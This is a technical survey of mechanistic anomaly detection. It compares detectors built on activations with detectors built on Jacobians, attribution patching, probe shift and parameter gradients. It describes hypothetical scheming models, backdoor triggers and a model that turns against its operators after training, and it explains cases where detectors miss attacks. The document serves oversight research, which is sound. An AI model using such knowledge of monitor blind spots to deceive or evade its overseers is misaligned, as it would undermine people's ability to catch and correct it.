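# Detecting anomalous model behavior from local computation or from activations

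## The same output for different reasons, and how detectors are tested

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of flagging outputs that a neural network produced for unusual reasons, even if the input and output look normal. A network computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, before it produces an answer, and it can reach the same answer on two inputs in quite different ways. Most detectors compare the activations on a new input with those on inputs that people already trust. A smaller group measures local computation, which is how the output depends on the input, the activations or the weights near a particular input. Which kind of detector better separates normal from abnormal reasons is an empirical question that is hard to test fairly.

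The problem in its present form comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 Alignment Research Center post by Paul Christiano on joint work with Mark Xu. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents.) Suppose a diamond sits in a vault under several cameras, and a model predicts very accurately what those cameras will record over the next hour. The model might predict footage of a diamond because the diamond will be there, or because a robber will swap in a fake between two frames or tamper with the cameras. The predicted footage is the same in each case, so nobody can tell from it whether the real diamond will still be there, which is all its owner cares about.

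The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes first finding an explanation, π, of why the model's weights produce a steady diamond on a set of inputs without tampering. For example, π might be that cameras pick up photons reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. ARC would then take a new input on which the model predicts a diamond and test whether π still accounts for the prediction. In the robbery it does not, because the arrangement of atoms changed between frames. More abstractly, let $f(x)$ be a number computed from the model's output and $\mathbb{E}[f]$ its average over the trusted inputs. For a new input $x^*$, ARC wants to know how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ π explains.

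A real explanation would combine many mechanisms, some of them possibly bad, so Christiano suggests a conservative version of the test. It flags $x^*$ as suspect if any part of π that accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the behavior on trusted inputs fails to account for the behavior on $x^*$. With ε at one in a thousand, such a part may leave out any mechanism behind fewer than one in a thousand of the trusted cases, so whoever builds the trusted set has to make sure that tampering is rarer than that.

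### What counts as a different reason

The weak point is the reliance on "explanation". Christiano wrote in 2022 that ARC had no adequate notion of one, and a former ARC researcher later reported in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that the group had nothing close to a working algorithm. Even the examples are hard to classify by intuition. Suppose no trusted example involves nanobots, and a robber then sends a swarm of them. The AI guarding the vault builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so the diamond stays where it was. The former ARC researcher doubts that any boundary could count this as the usual reason and still count camera tampering as an unusual one, and expects false alarms over something as ordinary as an unfamiliar drill. Christiano had raised a version of this problem, noting that if the trusted set contains no robbery attempts, a clever defense is an abnormal reason for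 the diamond to be safe.

The opposite error is also possible. In an interview with the podcast host Filan (2023), Xu discussed a model that checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50 and then turns against its operators. Its training ends on day 40. Xu argued that a detector should raise an alarm on day 50, even though the model runs the same check as before, because any explanation of its good behavior in training must include the fact that the check always came out the same way. Once the result changes, that explanation no longer holds. Xu conceded that, by the same logic, a harmless model might trigger an alarm the first time it reads a date in a new year.

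Empirical researchers mostly set the definition aside and specify the task by its parts. Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, lists a model, a distribution of trusted inputs on which its behavior is assumed to be normal, and a distribution of untrusted inputs that the detector has to sort into normal and anomalous. The detector's builder may have untrusted inputs to fit on, but has no labels for which ones are anomalous, since labels would make this ordinary supervised learning. Jenner adds that "anomalous mechanism" has no generally accepted formal definition and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, describe the same setup for a defender who receives trained weights and a small trusted set but knows nothing about how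 the model was trained. Their formulation covers several older problems, including backdoors, adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) and shortcuts.

Detecting unusual mechanisms is different from detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are inputs of a kind the model did not train on. An OOD input does not necessarily trigger an unusual mechanism. In Xu's example, a model that has learned to add is given two numbers larger than any in its training data. If it adds them with the same algorithm, there is no anomaly. An unusual mechanism can also run on an ordinary input, as it would in a model that misbehaves at random once in a billion runs.

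Xu divides the problem into two cases, depending on whether test inputs come from the same source as the trusted ones. If they do, and there are a million trusted inputs, a detector can flag every mechanism absent from those inputs with few false alarms, because harmless new mechanisms will appear on only about one in a million test inputs. If the source changes, that bound no longer holds, and the detector has to generalize.

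### Backdoors, foreign inputs and quirky models

Nobody can reliably produce a model that reasons deceptively on its own account, so experimenters use substitutes in which they know the right answer.

The most common substitute is the backdoor, a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model and sets off with a trigger in the input. Keenan and colleagues illustrate it with an image classifier that answers "airplane" either because the picture shows an airplane or because it contains a checkerboard pattern. ARC recommended backdoors because they give two clearly different mechanisms, success is easy to check, and even tiny models can be trained to have them. But backdoors are artificial, because an attacker trains the bad behavior in with examples. A scheming model, one that behaves well in training only to act otherwise later, would show the bad behavior without being trained on examples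 of it. Jenner points out that further training on trusted data is therefore a decent remedy for backdoors but useless against a scheming model, whose trusted data is just its normal training data. Triggers are also often conspicuous, so a detector may do well by recognizing the trigger without detecting anything about the mechanism.

OOD benchmarks are even easier to build. Researchers usually treat one dataset as normal and several others that share no categories with it as foreign, as *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) describes. When the photo collection ImageNet-1K is the normal set, the foreign sets are commonly iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Texture. Some researchers also separate "near" sets, which are close in meaning to the normal data, from "far" ones such as handwritten digits. The label records which dataset a picture came from, not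 what the network did with it, so a good result on such a benchmark is at best indirect evidence about the reasons for the network's output. The label also depends partly on what the detector is meant to find. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an input from a known class but a new domain, which counts as normal if the detector is looking for unknown classes and as foreign if it is looking for unknown domains.

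Quirky language models are a closer match to the diamond example. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and by a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. When Bob's rule gives the right answer, the two modes produce the same output for different reasons, so the team scores those questions separately from the ones on which Alice and Bob disagree. The trusted set holds only easy Alice questions, from the bottom quarter by difficulty, and the test set holds hard questions of both kinds, from the top quarter. A detector therefore also has to handle a shift in difficulty that is unrelated to Bob.

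In the original version, a detector could succeed by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice". Johnston and colleagues therefore gave each mode sixteen names and used different names in the trusted and test sets. The test is still far from the real target because the triggers are simple, fine-tuning repeatedly trained the model on both modes, and Bob's errors come from a bad heuristic, without any intent to deceive.

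### Scoring activations

Let $h(x)$ be the vector of activations at some layer when the network processes input $x$. For a language model, this vector may have thousands of entries. An activation detector records $h(x)$ for every trusted input, fits a description to those vectors, and scores each new vector by how poorly it matches that description. The method that turns features into a score is called the scoring rule.

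The standard rule is the Mahalanobis distance. Let μ be the mean of the trusted activations and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how far they spread in each direction and how they vary together. The squared distance is

$$D^2(x) = (h(x)-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu).$$

The inverse covariance puts every direction on the scale of its own normal variation. If trusted activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation, then a point 10 units out along the wide axis has $D^2 = 1$, and a point only 5 units out along the narrow axis has $D^2 = 25$. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, brought the rule into wide use for image classifiers. They compute a separate mean $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ but a single covariance for all of them, and take the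 distance to the nearest class:

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c).$$

The minus sign makes $M$ a confidence, high for normal inputs and low for strange ones.

A single Gaussian cloud is a crude description if the trusted points form several clumps of different density. The local outlier factor, from Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF* (2000), compares each point only with its neighbors. Take the $k$ nearest neighbors of a point $p$, a set $N_k(p)$, and average the distances from $p$ to them. (For stability, no distance to a neighbor counts as less than that neighbor's own distance to its $k$-th nearest point.) The inverse of this average is the local density, $\mathrm{lrd}_k(p)$, and

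$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \frac{\mathrm{lrd}_k(o)}{\mathrm{lrd}_k(p)}.$$

The ratio is about 1 deep inside a cluster. A point scores 3 if the density around it is one third of the density around its neighbors, even if its distances would be normal in a looser cluster. Breunig and colleagues start from Hawkins's older definition of an outlier as an observation so deviant that one suspects it "was generated by a different mechanism". For Hawkins, the mechanism is whatever produced the data. Activation detectors apply the idea to the network's computation, in the hope that a different computation produces activations in an unusual region.

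Both rules can score each test input alone, using only the trusted set. This is online detection, and an operator needs it to stop a bad action the first time it occurs. In offline detection, the whole batch of test inputs is available at once, still without labels, which can help a great deal. Suppose 100 of 200 test inputs are anomalous and all sit 2 standard deviations from the trusted mean in the same direction. None of them is alarming alone, since about one in twenty normal inputs lies at least that far out along any given axis. But across the batch, the variance in that direction is 1.5, compared with 1 in the trusted data, and no other direction shows an excess. EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, a report from Johnston and Belrose's research group, notes that this advantage depends on the anomalies resembling one another.

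The quantum entropy score exploits exactly such an excess. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, adapted it from an outlier score that Dong and colleagues had published in 2019, and used it to find poisoned examples in a training set. They first whiten the activations, which means rescaling them so that clean data would have variance 1 in every direction. With $\tilde h_i$ for the whitened vector of example $i$ and $\tilde\Sigma$ for the covariance of the whitened batch, the score is

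$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q\, \tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right).$$

At $\alpha = 0$, all directions count equally, and the score is the squared length of $\tilde h_i$ divided by the number of dimensions. This is in effect a Mahalanobis distance. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the direction of greatest excess variance counts. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$. In a two-dimensional version of the batch above, with variances 1.5 and 1, this puts 98% of the weight on the direction with variance 1.5. A point 2 units along that direction scores 3.93, and a point 2 units along the other scores 0.07. At $\alpha = 0$, both would score 2.

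SPECTRE assumes no trusted data, so it has to estimate the clean covariance from a contaminated set. EleutherAI's adaptation has an easier task because it can use trusted inputs. It whitens with their covariance and then looks for excess variance in the test batch.

### Measuring a detector

Most studies of mechanistic anomaly detection report the AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counted as half. Suppose four normal inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two anomalous ones score 3.5 and 5. The anomalous input scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score anomalous inputs lower than normal ones.

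OOD studies often also report FPR95, the share of foreign inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. If 10 of 40 foreign images pass, FPR95 is 25%. Lower is better. Lee and colleagues instead report the share of foreign images that the detector catches at that threshold, which is 100% minus FPR95. On one pair of datasets, the previous best method, ODIN, caught 45.6% and their method caught 90.9%, so FPR95 fell from 54.4% to 9.1%.

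Neither number is of much use for judging how well a detector handles rare disasters. A threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs raises 50,000 false alarms per million normal inputs, and AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator could tolerate.

### Same scoring rule, or whole methods

A study can compare features of local computation with activations in two ways, which support different conclusions. The first is to hold the scoring rule fixed and change only the features. Johnston and colleagues do this when they compute a Mahalanobis distance on activations and again on attributions, which are estimates of how much each internal component contributed to the output. The second is to compare complete methods, each with its own features, scoring rule and tuning. Keenan and colleagues test their detector this way against established detectors that work on activations.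 Their features come from changes to the weights, but much else in their method is different too. They use correlation instead of distance, and for images they average the correlations within each class and keep the highest average. If one method performs better in such a comparison, practitioners have a reason to choose it, but they can't tell whether its features caused the improvement.

The steps added to a detector's core score can determine whether it beats a rival, as Lee and colleagues' own breakdown of their Mahalanobis detector shows. They used a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs), with images of house numbers as the foreign set. The plain Mahalanobis distance on the last layer caught 54.5% of foreign images at the usual threshold, compared with 86.6% for ODIN. Nudging each input along the gradient of the score beforehand raised the figure to 92.3%. Combining scores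 from several layers without the nudge gave 91.5%, and doing both gave 96.4%. Because the nudge uses a gradient with respect to the input, this well-known activation detector is partly a detector of local computation.

Changing only the scoring rule can affect results about as much. In one of Hayase and colleagues' experiments, which used the same activations for every setting, 69 of the 250 poisoned examples remained after filtering at $\alpha = 0$, 30 at $\alpha = 4$ and 97 at $\alpha = \infty$.

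Holding the rule fixed removes that source of confusion but introduces another. A rule built for one kind of feature may work poorly on another, and the comparison then understates what the second kind contains. This probably happened when EleutherAI tested attributions on questions about city populations. A two-dimensional plot of the first layer's attributions clearly separated normal from anomalous inputs, but the local outlier factor, which also relies on neighborhoods, did worse on them than the team expected from the plot.

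## How Jacobians and attributions become detector features

Measures of local computation all start from the derivative of some network output with respect to the network's inputs, activations or weights. A detector passes this derivative to a scoring rule, sometimes after multiplying it by a change in activations. The resulting features range in size from 32 numbers per layer to several billion per input, and some respond to unusual activations as well as unusual computation.

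### The Jacobian and the linear map at one input

Suppose an input has produced the activations $h$ at some layer, and let $F$ be the function that the remaining layers compute from them. The Jacobian of $F$ at $h$ has the entries

$$J_{ij}(h) = \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial h_j},$$

so entry $(i,j)$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes when activation $j$ changes and the others stay fixed. For a small change $\delta$ in the activations, $F(h+\delta) \approx F(h) + J(h)\,\delta$. If $F$ returns a single number, the Jacobian has only one row, the gradient $\nabla F$.

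In a plain feedforward network, each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_\ell$, adds a constant vector and applies a nonlinear function to every entry. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025), which applies control theory to interpretability, writes the Jacobian of one such layer as

$$J_\ell = D_\ell W_\ell,$$

where $D_\ell$ is a diagonal matrix of the nonlinear function's slopes at the current input. The Jacobian of a stack of layers is the product of these matrices. The weights are the same for every input, so if two inputs have different Jacobians, the slopes must differ.

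The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so each slope is 1 or 0 and $D_\ell$ records which units are on. All inputs with the same pattern of on and off units form a linear region. Inside that region the network is a linear function plus a constant, so the approximation above is exact and the Jacobian is the same at every point. This is the simplest case of a per-input linearization, the linear function that best matches the network close to one input.

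Language models have no such regions, because their activation functions are smooth and their attention and normalization layers are also nonlinear. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) builds a different kind of linear map for them. For example, the Swish function, $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, has a value of 0.731 and an ordinary derivative of 0.928 at $x = 1$. Golden holds the sigmoid factor at its current value, 0.731, and treats only the remaining $x$ as variable, which gives the linear function $0.731x$. Holding the nonlinear factors fixed in the same way for attention and normalization yields a "detached" Jacobian, with one square matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's input vector and summing the results reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million.

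This reconstruction holds only at the input for which Golden computed it. If $x$ rises from 1 to 1.1, Swish rises by 0.094, while the ordinary derivative predicts 0.093 and the detached derivative predicts 0.073. The ordinary Jacobian therefore describes how the output responds to small changes in the input, while the detached Jacobian describes how the output is built from the input. Either could serve as a detector feature.

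Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, built an image anomaly score directly on a linear map of the second kind. They use B-cos networks, in which a unit with weights $w$ computes

$$(w \cdot x)\,|\cos\angle(x,w)|^{B-1}.$$

The second factor depends on the input, but at any one input it is a number that rescales $w$, so the whole network reduces to a single linear map $\theta(x)$ for each image. Training pushes this map to line up with the parts of the image that drive the output. The novelty score is $1 - \cos\angle(\theta(x), x)$, which is high when much of the image plays no part in the network's output. The score compares the map with the image, so it needs no stored maps from normal images. Sivaprasad and Fritz can also start the map at a middle layer to look for novelty in higher-level features. They add the score to an ordinary distance between activations. On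 MVTec, a set of product photographs with small defects, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.893, compared with 0.864 for a rival based on feature distance. PatchCore, which compares small image patches, reached 0.991. All three are complete methods with different networks, so the figures don't isolate the value of the linear map.

### A network with two activations

A small example shows how Jacobians and activations can differ as detector features. Suppose a layer has two activations, $(a_1, a_2)$, and the rest of the network computes $\max(a_1, a_2)$. This is a ReLU network, since $\max(a_1,a_2) = a_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2)$, and it has two linear regions. The Jacobian is $(1, 0)$ where $a_1$ is larger and $(0, 1)$ where $a_2$ is larger.

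The trusted points are (3, 0.8), (3, 2.8), (5, 0.8) and (5, 2.8). Their mean is (4, 1.8), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1. The Mahalanobis distance therefore equals the Euclidean distance from the mean, which is 1.41 for every trusted point. $a_1$ determines the output at all four points.

The test point (2.9, 3.0) has output 3, the same as (3, 0.8), but here $a_2$ determines it. Its Mahalanobis distance is $\sqrt{1.1^2 + 1.2^2} = 1.63$, only a little above those of the trusted points. If normal activations followed a Gaussian distribution with this mean and spread, 27% of them would lie farther out. The Jacobian, however, has changed from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a value it takes at no trusted point.

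In the reverse case, the point (9, 1.8) lies at distance 5, far outside the trusted cloud, but its Jacobian is still (1, 0). It resembles Xu's example of a model that uses its usual method to add numbers larger than any in its training data. If the point is harmless, the activation detector raises a false alarm, but if an attacker has pushed $a_1$ up to 9 to get a large output, the Jacobian detector misses the attack.

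The flip at (2.9, 3.0) is also inconclusive, because the trusted point (3, 2.8) is only 0.22 away, just across the boundary between the regions. Under the same Gaussian assumption, $a_2$ would exceed $a_1$ on about 6% of normal inputs, and four trusted points are too few to reveal this. A detector that treated every flip as an anomaly would flag all of these normal inputs.

Scoring is also difficult because all four trusted Jacobians are identical, so their covariance matrix is zero and has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a small constant to its diagonal. The flipped Jacobian's distance is then 14.1 with a constant of 0.01 and 141 with 0.0001. The flip stands out either way, but the constant, not the data, determines the size of the score.

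### Attribution patching

A language model's full Jacobian is too large for most purposes. Attributions reduce it to each component's contribution to one chosen number, such as the model's preference for "Yes" over "No". Activation patching measures these contributions directly by replacing one component's activation, running the later layers again and recording the change in the output. It requires a separate run for each component.

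Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaced these runs with a linear estimate. If component $i$ has the activation $a_i$ and its replacement is $a_i'$, the estimated change in the output $F$ is

$$\hat\Delta_i = \nabla_{a_i} F \cdot (a_i' - a_i),$$

the gradient multiplied by the difference. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components at once. In Nanda's setting, the replacement comes from a second prompt that differs in one detail, so the method takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimated that this makes patching every attention head at every position about 30,000 times faster for GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. (An attention head is a unit that moves information between tokens, and a layer typically has dozens.) The estimates also add up: the attribution of a whole attention layer is the sum over its heads. Nanda found the approximation decent for small pieces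 such as the output of one head, but bad for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

Nanda intended the technique for exploring how models work. Johnston and colleagues used it to produce features for anomaly detection, and they say they were the first to do so. Their output $F$ is the difference between the model's logits for "Yes" and "No", which are its raw scores before it converts them into probabilities. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logits because most patching effects add up linearly in them, while probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. For each layer, Johnston and colleagues estimate one effect per head and pass the resulting vector to a scoring rule.

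A detector has no matching second prompt to supply the replacement value. The simplest alternative is each head's mean activation $\mu$. Storing the means in advance also removes the second forward pass.

Another choice replaces only part of the activation. Principal components are the directions along which a set of activations varies most. For a component with unit vector $u_k$, the detector moves the activation to its average position along $u_k$ and leaves everything else alone. The estimated effect is

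$$e_k = -(\nabla F \cdot u_k)\,\big(u_k \cdot (a - \mu)\big).$$

Johnston and colleagues use the top ten components. The $e_k$ for a complete set of components sum to the estimated effect of replacing the whole activation with its mean. The separate $e_k$ can therefore reveal effects that cancel in the sum. If one component contributes +2 and another −2, the estimated effect of mean replacement is 0, as it would be for a head with no influence.

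A third variant drops the replacement and records only the length of each head's gradient. It measures how sensitive the output is to the head, whatever the head's current activation.

EleutherAI also tried edge attribution patching, which estimates how much one unit affects the output through a specific later unit. It multiplies the change in the first unit's output by the gradient at the second unit's input. EleutherAI swapped activations between otherwise identical Alice and Bob prompts and found that the connection from the layer 30 MLP to the layer 31 MLP (MLPs are the layers between attention layers) seemed to play a large part in switching between the two modes on several datasets. The swap requires known anomalous prompts, so it can't serve as a detector, but the result suggests that features built only from attention heads may miss an important part of the mechanism.

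In *Gradient Short-Circuit*, Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) use the same linear estimate in a different way to detect foreign images. They start from the idea that a network's confidence in a foreign image often depends on a few features. Their detector finds the 5% of features to which the top class's logit is most sensitive and sets them to zero. It then uses gradients to estimate the new logits, without a second forward pass, and computes a confidence score from them. With CIFAR-10 as the normal set, FPR95 averaged 7.9% over six foreign sets, compared with 13.9% for the next best method. This comparison, too, is between whole methods, and the score measures confidence after the features are zeroed, not how the image's gradients differ from those of trusted images.

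### Where the linear estimate goes wrong

The max network also shows how attribution patching can fail. The table gives the estimated and true effects of setting each activation to its mean, first $a_1$ to 4 and then $a_2$ to 1.8.

| Point | Output | Activation distance | Jacobian | Estimated effects | True effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.8) | 3 | 1.41 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (3, 2.8) | 3 | 1.41 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
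| (5, 0.8) | 5 | 1.41 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| (5, 2.8) | 5 | 1.41 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| (2.9, 3.0) | 3 | 1.63 | (0, 1) | (0, −1.2) | (1, −0.1) |
| (9, 1.8) | 9 | 5 | (1, 0) | (−5, 0) | (−5, 0) |

At (2.9, 3.0), the gradient for $a_2$ is 1, so attribution patching predicts that lowering $a_2$ by 1.2, to 1.8, will lower the output by 1.2. The output falls by only 0.1, because it equals $a_1$ once $a_2$ drops below 2.9. For $a_1$, the method underestimates the effect. The gradient is 0, so it predicts no change, but raising $a_1$ to 4 raises the output by 1. This second error is a false negative, because the method misses a component that affects the output. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) traced false negatives in language models to two kinds of failure and modified the method to reduce them.

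A more accurate estimate of patching effects is not necessarily a better feature for anomaly detection. In this example, the linear estimates are less accurate but more useful. The true effects at (2.9, 3.0) are almost the same as those at (3, 0.8). With 0.01 added to the diagonal of the covariance, the true effects at (2.9, 3.0) have a Mahalanobis distance of 1.4, compared with 1.0 for the trusted points, while the linear estimates have a distance of 12. This is because exact patching measures the result of a large replacement, after which a different activation may determine the output, whereas the gradient depends only on which activation determines it before the replacement.

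The last row shows that attributions also respond to unusual activations. The Jacobian at (9, 1.8) is normal, but the attribution multiplies it by a difference of −5, so a detector based on attributions flags the point much as an activation detector would. Attributions are unaffected by an unusual activation only where the output does not depend on it. For example, the point (4, −8.2) has activation distance 10, but both its attributions are zero because $a_2$ has no influence there.

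Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error in real language models. They write it as

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}, \qquad \delta = a' - a,$$

where $\Delta$ is the true effect and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. The first term measures curvature, meaning how much the gradient changes along the path from the old activation to the new one. The curvature comes mostly from the later layers and hardly at all from the component itself.

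Johnston and colleagues average the error over the five heads with the largest true effects and divide it by the range of true effects. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models they tested, the error was 20% on a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence and 53% on recalling facts. Adding the curvature term cut these figures to 8% and 51%, and splitting the replacement into five smaller steps cut them to 4% and 49%. For Pythia-410M, a much smaller model, a single correction on the name task overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. The correction also assumes that the later layers are smooth. In the max network, the second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the boundary, where they don't exist, so the correction would be zero and the estimate would stay at −1.2.

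*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found patterns in some of the error. On a single prompt, the errors of many components share a sign, and each component tends to be off in a similar way across prompts of one task. A few exact measurements can therefore correct the other estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% for the same computing time as measuring the largest estimated effects exactly.

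A detector may not need this correction. If attribution patching overstates a head's effect by 0.5 on every input, trusted or not, the trusted mean also rises by 0.5, and the Mahalanobis distance does not change. Only errors that vary between inputs affect the score. Some of that variation is noise, but some of it can help the detector identify anomalies, as the max network shows.

### Probe shift

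A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used probes for the first quirky-model detector, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained one probe per layer to predict the model's answer on Alice's easy questions, combined the probes' outputs into one vector, and scored it by Mahalanobis distance. This is still an activation detector, although it reduces each layer to one number.

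Probe shift applies attribution patching to the probes. Let $p_i$ be the output of the probe at layer $i$, and let $a_j$ be the activation of a head in an earlier layer. EleutherAI defines the feature as the estimated effect of a replacement on the model's output minus its estimated effect on the probe's output:

$$s_{ij} = (\nabla_{a_j} F - \nabla_{a_j} p_i) \cdot (a_j' - a_j).$$

Suppose replacing an attention head on a trusted input would lower the model's output by 2.0 and the probe's by 1.9. The feature is the difference, −0.1, and the probe evidently uses much the same information as the model's later layers. If the figures on another input are 2.0 and 0.2, the feature is −1.8, and the head affects the model's output by a route the probe did not learn from trusted inputs.

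Johnston and colleagues instead describe probe shift as an estimate of how much interventions in the network can reduce the probe's accuracy. Their version uses only this reduction, without subtracting it from the effect on the model. Both versions use a probe trained only on trusted data, so neither needs examples of anomalies.

EleutherAI found that the results depended unusually little on the choice of layer. Its plots for the city population questions may explain why, since the pattern visible in the layer 4 features persisted through the rest of the network. Perhaps this happens because an intervention in the first layer erases the "Bob" name and so disturbs every later probe. If so, probe shift on this dataset detects how much the answer depends on the name, which is a real difference in mechanism but a fairly easy one to find.

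### Parameter gradients

Besides derivatives with respect to activations, a detector can use the parameter gradient $\nabla_w \ell(x)$, the vector of derivatives of a loss $\ell$ on one input $x$ with respect to the weights $w$. Training uses this gradient to update the network. At test time the correct answer is not available, so a detector has to compute the loss from something else, such as the model's own prediction.

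A weighted version of the max network shows what parameter gradients add. Its output is $\max(w_1 a_1, w_2 a_2)$, with both weights equal to 1. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is (3, 0) or (5, 0) for the trusted points, (0, 3) for (2.9, 3.0), and (9, 0) for (9, 1.8). Both test points now stand out, the first because a different weight affects the output and the second because the activation is large. Parameter gradients combine these two kinds of information because the gradient for a weight matrix is the product of the activations entering the layer and the sensitivity at its output. This factorization makes the last layer's gradient easy to analyze.

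The mixture can make a detector more sensitive, but it also makes the result harder to interpret, because the activations inside the gradient may be the reason a gradient-based score works well. Keenan and colleagues use parameters differently. Their method builds on influence functions, which measure how far two inputs depend on the same weights, so it compares pairs of inputs instead of scoring each gradient as a vector.

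### What the features cost

Johnston and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Both models have 32 layers, with 32 attention heads per layer and a width (the number of activations per token at each layer) of 4,096. For a model of this size, the features compare as follows.

| Feature | Numbers per input | Computation beyond running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at one layer, one token | 4,096 | none |
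| Full Jacobian from one layer to another, one token | 16.8 million | up to 4,096 backward passes between the two layers |
| Gradient of one output at one layer, one token | 4,096 | one backward pass |
| Attribution patching with mean replacement | 32 per layer | one backward pass |
| Attribution patching with ten principal components | 320 per layer | one backward pass |
| Probe shift with mean replacement | 32 per layer before the probe | one backward pass for the output and one per probe |
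| Parameter gradient | 7 to 8 billion | one backward pass |

Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Scoring an input by attributions therefore takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model alone, while the model already computes activations when it produces its answer. Correcting the attributions with Zhang and Wang's curvature term takes about two more backward passes per head, so correcting all 1,024 heads would take about 2,000 passes per input.

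Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per row, or 4,096 passes for activations of width 4,096. Its size is an even bigger obstacle. The Jacobian for a single token's effect on itself has 16.8 million entries. In a 100-token prompt, the last token's activations depend on all 100 positions, which brings the total to 1.7 billion. A covariance matrix for the entries of even one token's Jacobian would have about 280 trillion elements, so applying the Mahalanobis distance requires compressing the Jacobian first.

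In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) shrink the Jacobian for interpretability research by describing the input and output of an MLP layer with sparse autoencoders. These rewrite activations in terms of tens of thousands of features, with only a few active at a time. Computed naively, the Jacobians for a batch of 1,000 tokens would have about a trillion entries. But if only 32 features are active on each side, only a 32-by-32 block matters for each token, which is about a million times fewer entries. A hand-derived formula gives this block in three matrix multiplications. They trained their autoencoders to make these Jacobians sparse, which worked much better on trained language models than on the same architectures with random weights. Jacobians therefore seem to reflect structure that a model learns, although this doesn't show that the structure differs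 between normal and anomalous inputs.

Computing the parameter gradient for one input takes only one backward pass, but storing it takes a lot of space. At two bytes per number, the gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, and the gradients for 1,000 trusted inputs take up 16 terabytes. A detector therefore has to use gradients from only a few layers, compress each gradient, or reduce it to a single number such as its norm.

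### Whether derivatives contain new information

After training, the weights are fixed, so the activations $h$ at a layer determine everything the later layers do, including their Jacobian $J$. So $J = \varphi(h)$ for some fixed function $\varphi$, and any score $s(J)$ is also a score $s(\varphi(h))$ of the activations. The best possible detector on activations is therefore at least as good as the best possible detector on Jacobians. The same is true of attributions computed from the gradient at that layer, since the replacement values they use are constants.

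The argument requires the complete activations at every token position that later layers can use. With 4,096 activations per token, a 100-token prompt has 409,600 per layer. A detector that records only the last token's activations misses information that later attention layers may still use, and a gradient can recover some of it. Parameter gradients for earlier layers also depend on computation before layer $h$, so the activations at layer $h$ need not determine these gradients, although the input and the weights still do.

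A Jacobian can also contain less information than the activations. In the max network, the inputs (3, 0.8) and (9, 1.8) have the same Jacobian, so a detector that uses only the Jacobian cannot distinguish them. The same is true of any two inputs in the same linear region of a ReLU network. In smooth networks, the Jacobian usually changes at least slightly from point to point, so it is less clear how much information is lost.

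Derivatives could still have a practical advantage. The activations are a function of the prompt, so they too contain no information that the text doesn't, yet they are far easier to score. In the max network, an activation detector could separate (2.9, 3.0) from the trusted points by checking whether $a_2$ exceeds $a_1$. The Mahalanobis distance can't do this because it ignores which differences matter to the later layers, information that the Jacobian provides.

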